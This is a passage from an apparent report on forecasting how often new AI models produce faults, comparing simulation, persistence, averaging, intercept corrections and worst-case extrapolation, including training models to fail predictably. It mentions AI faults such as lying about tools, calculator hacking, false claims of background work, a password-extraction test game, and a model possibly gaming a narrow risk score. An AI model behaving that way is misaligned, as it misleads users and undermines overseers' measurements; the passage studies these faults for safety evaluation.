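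| New model | Simulation | Persistence | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, in retrospect | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2, in retrospect | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4, blind | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| All three releases | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| All three, without extremism in GPT-5.1 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The simulation was more accurate than persistence for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but less accurate for GPT-5.2. A developer who used whichever forecast had done better on the previous release would therefore have chosen the worse one for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average of the two came second for every release. Over all three releases, it was slightly less accurate than the simulation, but that result depends on one forecast out of 27, for extremist content in GPT-5.1. The rate rose almost 18-fold from GPT-5's, which was only 0.1 per 100,000 replies. Without that case, the average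 was more accurate than either forecast.

This pattern fits the idea of averaging as insurance better than the GPT-5.4 figures alone do. But it covers only three releases, and the nine categories exclude calculator hacking and lying about tools, where the forecasts differed most.

Later releases have added little evidence so far. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes forecasts made from GPT-5.4 traffic and warns that they sometimes contained "significant biases". By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. OpenAI says it will make such checks a priority for future cards. It still uses the simulation and lists it among its methods in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026).

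In April, OpenAI forecast about 56 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its July simulations of the two models found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the drop must therefore have come from something other than the new model, such as changes to the simulation, the grading or the traffic. A persistence forecast based on the April figure would have been about six times too high by the July measurements.

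For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 on its own traffic to check the simulation. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. Chance could account for most of the disallowed content error but not all of the misalignment error. The company predicted what would change with the new model by comparing simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, so that errors affecting both would cancel.

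## Correcting an error that all the forecasts share

OpenAI's comparison of two simulations cancels errors that affect both, which averaging forecasts cannot do. Averaging can make such errors harder to notice, because a panel of similar evaluators becomes more confident while staying almost as biased as any one member (*Decision System Engineering*, 2026).

A forecaster can reduce a shared error by estimating it from past errors and subtracting the estimate from new forecasts. The alternatives are to address the cause of the error or to change the AI system to make it easier to forecast.

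### Adding back the average past error

An intercept correction adds the average of recent errors, measured as outcome minus forecast, to the next forecast. If a method's forecasts were too low by 4, 6 and 5 per 100,000 replies at the last three releases, the forecaster adds 5 to the next one. When the correction is applied to log rates, it multiplies every forecast rate by a constant.

Suppose a method has a steady bias b and its errors otherwise vary independently with variance v. Its expected squared error is b² + v. Subtracting the average of T past errors removes the bias, but that average has variance v/T, so the expected squared error becomes v + v/T, or 2v with a single past error. The correction therefore helps only if b² is larger than v/T, that is, if the size of the bias exceeds the standard error of the average past error.

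*Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) derives this trade-off for economic models with several variables. After a one-off shift in level, adding the latest error to all later forecasts removes the bias completely. But the latest error also contains that period's random disturbance, so the error variance doubles one period ahead and more than doubles further ahead. Averaging several recent errors adds less variance and still removes the bias if all of them reflect the shift.

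They tried this on British wages, prices and unemployment. They fitted a model to data up to the end of 1979 and forecast the period up to early 1993, during which the old relationship between wages and prices seems to have changed. Each cell of the table shows the bias, standard deviation and total error of the wage forecasts, in percent. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the variance. All the forecasts were too high on average.

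| Quarters ahead | No correction | Corrected by latest error | Corrected by average of latest four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 / 1.4 / 1.7 | 0.1 / 1.2 / 1.2 | 0.2 / 1.1 / 1.1 |
| 4 | 3.6 / 3.8 / 5.2 | 0.9 / 4.4 / 4.5 | 1.3 / 2.9 / 3.2 |
| 8 | 6.8 / 4.4 / 8.1 | 2.5 / 8.4 / 8.8 | 3.0 / 4.9 / 5.7 |
| 12 | 8.9 / 3.7 / 9.6 | 3.2 / 12.2 / 12.6 | 4.1 / 8.0 / 9.0 |

For forecasts twelve quarters ahead, correcting by the latest error removed almost two thirds of the bias but more than tripled the standard deviation, so the total error rose. Correcting by the average of four errors lowered the total error at every horizon in the table. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) also considers a partial correction, in which the correlation between successive errors determines how much of the latest error to carry forward.

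Weather services routinely correct their forecasts this way. *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (2022) describes the procedure of ECMWF, the European weather centre. The centre's forecast is the average of 51 runs of its model. The correction subtracts the model's average prediction for that time of year and adds the average of the actual measurements. The model's average comes from "reforecasts", which are forecasts for the same dates in the past 20 years.

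AI developers can produce reforecasts too. When a developer changes a simulation, the errors measured with the earlier version may no longer apply, so the developer can run the new version on older models whose real fault rates are known.

### A correction for the GPT-5 forecasts

The GPT-5 simulation looks like a good candidate for an intercept correction because its forecasts were too low on average for three releases in a row. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content with published rates, the geometric mean of the ratio of Williams and colleagues' forecasts to the real rates was 0.75 for GPT-5.1, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.75 for GPT-5.4. A developer using the errors for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to make the correction would have multiplied the GPT-5.4 forecasts by 1.375.

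Correcting the shared error lowers the forecasts' mean squared log error from 0.279 to 0.196. Averaging the same forecasts with the persistence forecast raises it to 0.342. The persistence forecast was also about 25% too low on average, so averaging could not remove the bias.

However, nearly all of the gain comes from extremist content. The correction raises the forecast for this category from 1.3 to 1.8 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 4.6. The forecast of 1.3 corresponds to only two faulty replies among about 200,000 simulated ones. Without this category, and with the factor refitted to the other eight, the correction raises the error from 0.115 to 0.124.

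The correction improves six of the nine category forecasts and worsens three. It raises the forecast for harassment from 36.5 to 50.2, closer to the actual 63.4. It also raises the forecast for help with violent wrongdoing from 15.9, which was exactly right, to 21.9.

Eighteen past errors are too few to estimate the factor precisely. Even if the errors were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.04 to 1.8. A factor learned from GPT-5.1 alone would have reduced the error for GPT-5.2 from 0.69 to 0.57, which gives some further support for a correction, and that gain doesn't depend on extremist content. But Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for both earlier releases in retrospect, so this test only approximates what a developer could have done at the time.

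One could instead correct the forecast for each fault by that fault's average past error. This works well for harassment, where the forecasts were 55%, 52% and 58% of the real rate for the three releases. The corrected GPT-5.4 forecast would have been 68.3. The correction works badly for self-harm, where the simulation was roughly right for GPT-5.1 and almost four times too low for GPT-5.2. It would have raised the GPT-5.4 forecast from 5.5 to 10.2, when the real rate was 3.7. With only two past errors to average per fault, the added variance outweighs the reduction in bias.

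A more promising correction uses the simulation's error on the old model. The developer runs both models on the same conversations, then multiplies the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. For hate, GPT-5.2's real rate was 17.9, and the simulated rates were 14.3 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is 17.9 × 25.1/14.3 = 31.4, compared with its real rate of 39.0. Any error that multiplies both simulated rates by the same factor cancels.

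The table compares the mean squared log errors of these methods for GPT-5.4.

| Forecast | All nine categories | Without extremist content |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.279 | 0.115 |
| Simulation averaged with persistence | 0.342 | 0.123 |
| Simulation with one factor for all faults | 0.196 | 0.124 |
| Simulation with a separate factor for each fault | 0.411 | 0.254 |
| Old real rate times simulated change | about 0.20 | 0.066 |

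The last method does best once extremist content is left out, but its results on the earlier releases are mixed. It would have lowered the error for GPT-5.2 from 0.69 to 0.62 and raised the error for GPT-5.1 from 0.18 to roughly 0.8. Most of that increase again comes from extremist content, because GPT-5's rate was too low to measure well and the method multiplies any error in that rate. The comparison covers only disallowed content, so it doesn't show whether the method would have helped with calculator hacking.

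### Why recalibration leaves much of the error

Instead of a constant, a forecaster can fit a line that converts forecasts into outcomes:

log of outcome = a + b × log of forecast

This is a form of recalibration. In their study of Fermi problems, Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted such a line for each language model on nine tenths of the questions and applied it to the rest. Before recalibration, averaging thirty answers reduced the error of a single answer by 1.5% for the median model. After recalibration, the reduction was 4.3% for the median model and 12.9% for the model that gained most. Recalibration removed the overall bias but hardly changed the variance of the error specific to each question, which rose by a median of 0.5%.

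Suppose a model answers "one million" to two questions whose true values are 100,000 and ten million. A formula that uses only the model's answer must give both questions the same corrected value. The GPT-5.4 forecasts have the same problem. The simulation gave similar rates for four faults, between 10.6 and 12.1 per 100,000, but the real rates were 13.7 for violence, 11.4 for non-violent wrongdoing, 8.3 for false claims of background work, and 32.1 for replies that encourage emotional dependence.

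Recalibration also did not correct the models' tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. The fitted line had a slope b below one, so it moved the estimates even closer together. An unusually high estimate is often high partly because of error, so moving it towards the middle lowers the average error.

Corrections of this kind all need past outcomes. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes a method that needs none but asks each forecaster to also guess the average forecast of the others. If the average forecast is f and the average guess is g, the corrected forecast is 3f − 2g. Suppose several forecasters have read the same report, and each also has private evidence of a higher fault rate. Their forecasts average 26, but their guesses average 23 because they expect the others to rely on the report. The corrected forecast is 3 × 26 − 2 × 23 = 32.

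A plain average gives too much weight to information the forecasters share, and the method corrects for this. Its expected squared error is smaller than the plain average's in all the settings the paper considers. But if all the forecasters lack the same fact, their forecasts and guesses will probably agree, and the formula then leaves the average unchanged. It would not have revealed, for example, that a simulation was using the wrong software.

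### Repairing the cause or adding different evidence

Judging by the published scores, the improvements that Williams and colleagues made between their two registered sets of GPT-5.4 forecasts roughly halved the simulation's total loss, from about 4.9 to 2.35 thousandths. Averaging the improved forecasts with persistence would have reduced the loss by another third, to 1.55. The improvements and the averaging complement each other because they reduce different errors.

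A developer can check for environment error before a release by running the old model on its own traffic. For GPT-5.2, the simulated rate of harassment was 37.6 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 56.0. Neither a new model nor new requests can explain this gap, so the developer could have investigated it before releasing GPT-5.4.

A correction that targets the wrong cause can make errors worse. Fortuna and Bertalanič suspected that arithmetic was causing some of the errors in Fermi problems, so they had the models list the factors and let software multiply them. The share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The models had mostly chosen the wrong factors, and multiplying several wrong factors could give an answer further off than a direct guess.

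Two other changes looked better. Giving each model in a team a different template for breaking down the problem lowered the team's error by 4.6%, but the result was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Skipping one of the 28 layers in a small model lowered its error by about 11%, and the part of the error shared by repeated answers also fell, but the test covered only that model and 150 questions.

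When nobody can fix the cause of a shared error, a forecast that the cause does not affect is very useful, even if it is crude. In the earlier example, no number of similar forecasts could bring the expected squared error below 0.25. Suppose the developer adds one unbiased forecast with an independent error and an expected squared error of 0.50, twice that floor. Averaging it equally with the old combined forecast reduces the expected squared error to (0.25 + 0.50)/4, or about 0.19.

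A limited early release could supply such evidence. The simulation's forecast for calculator hacking implied 0.34 cases in 20,000 replies, whereas the real rate implied about seven. If the forecast had been right, even four cases would have had a probability below one in 2,000. However, this check can reveal the error only after some users have encountered the fault, and early users may differ from later ones. A sample of 20,000 replies is also too small to provide much evidence about a fault that occurs once in a million.

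### Extrapolating the worst case

Some failures are so harmful that developers need to predict them before they first occur. Jones and colleagues use a small set of test requests to estimate how likely the riskiest request in a much larger deployment is to cause a failure. Even if every test reply is safe, each request has some probability p of producing a bad one. Developers can calculate p directly for a specific reply, or estimate it by sampling many replies.

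The method turns each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. Extending the line gives the score that one request in a million should exceed.

A straight line means that ln p shrinks in magnitude by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in the number of requests. Suppose that one test request in 100 has a p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1%. The logarithm has then shrunk by a quarter, from −9.2 to −6.9. If it keeps shrinking at this rate, the worst request in 10,000 will have a p of about 0.6%, the worst in 100,000 about 2%, and the worst in a million about 5%.

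Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with requests for dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The study never extrapolated more than about a thousandfold, and the test and deployment requests always came from the same source.

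The forecasts were less cautious with other models and requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. It used real user prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic, and counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. Forecasts based on 44 test prompts were too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

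A forecast can fall short in this way for two reasons. The highest scores may rise faster than a straight line, or deployment may contain a rare kind of request that the test set lacks. Suppose 0.3% of requests are especially risky. A test set of 44 requests has an 88% chance of containing none of them, in which case the line describes only ordinary requests. But 891 deployment requests have a 93% chance of containing at least one risky request.

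Averaging several extrapolations would not help much, because they would all use a test set that lacks the risky kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a more flexible formula for the tail has the same limitation.

More test data helps, but it can change the direction of the error. With one small model and a somewhat broader set of prompts, the forecast for ten times as many prompts was too low on average when it used 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and clearly too high with 25,000. The scores may level off near a maximum, which a straight line does not capture, but the experiments do not confirm this explanation. A constant correction learned from test sets of one size could therefore worsen forecasts made from test sets of another size.

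### Training a system to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. Their training repeats four steps:

1. Score a large set of tasks and split it at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment.
2. Fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set.
3. Compare the line with the highest scores in the simulated deployment.
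4. Adjust the model to reduce the squared differences, using only those adjustments to individual scores that would lower them.

The fourth step includes this restriction because a model could otherwise become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without the restriction, the forecasts improved while the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

The main experiments used two artificial settings. In one, a language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it, and in the other, a software agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Both settings included a rare, risky kind of task that small test sets usually missed. The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the squared forecast error on new sets of tasks. "Correction" is a line fitted to past forecasts and outcomes, as in recalibration.

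| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correction only | below 6 | 6 |
| Ordinary training to reduce risk | below 6 | 15 |
| Ordinary training and correction | below 6 | 26 |
| Training for forecastability | about 60 | 14 |
| Training for forecastability and correction | about 75 | 52 |

In the password game, the typical error in the highest probability fell from a factor of about 57 to a factor of 1.8. Correction alone reduced the error much less, because it doesn't identify which test sets have missed a risky task. On the grid, training for forecastability improved the forecasts more than ordinary training did only when the researchers added the correction.

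Changing the model can reduce an error that many forecasting methods share. In a harder version of the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum tested five variants of the extrapolation, none of which had been used in training. For the two model sizes they report, the variants' squared errors fell by factors of 153 to 632.

These large factors overstate how much more regular the model's failures became. Training also lowered the highest probability of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude and brought the risk scores closer together, which makes any forecast of them more accurate. In a separate run on the harder game, training reduced the squared error 185-fold. When adjusted for the scores' narrower spread, however, the error was about five times as large as before training. A developer might still welcome the lower risk, but could not conclude from the smaller error that the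 tail had become straighter.

A gentler version of the training, which limits how far the scores may move, reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on toxic prompts from WildChat. Most of this gain remained after the same adjustment. On the toxic prompts, the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. In the first attempt on the toxic prompts, the safeguard against unwanted changes checked the wrong part of the reply, and the models that the researchers examined answered ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks.

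Training against a risk score can also make the score less informative. The password score covered only the first piece of text in each reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of one model. The original revealed the password in 388 replies, and the trained version in none.

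The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems whose deployment matters most. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method only on new sets of the kinds of tasks used in training. The method handled a difference between test and deployment prompts, but only because the training included samples of both. It requires scores for a large simulated deployment during training, so it suits developers who will need many later forecasts from small test sets. The experiments concern the highest risk among many requests and don't show whether similar training would make the average rate of a fault, such as lying about tools, easier to predict.
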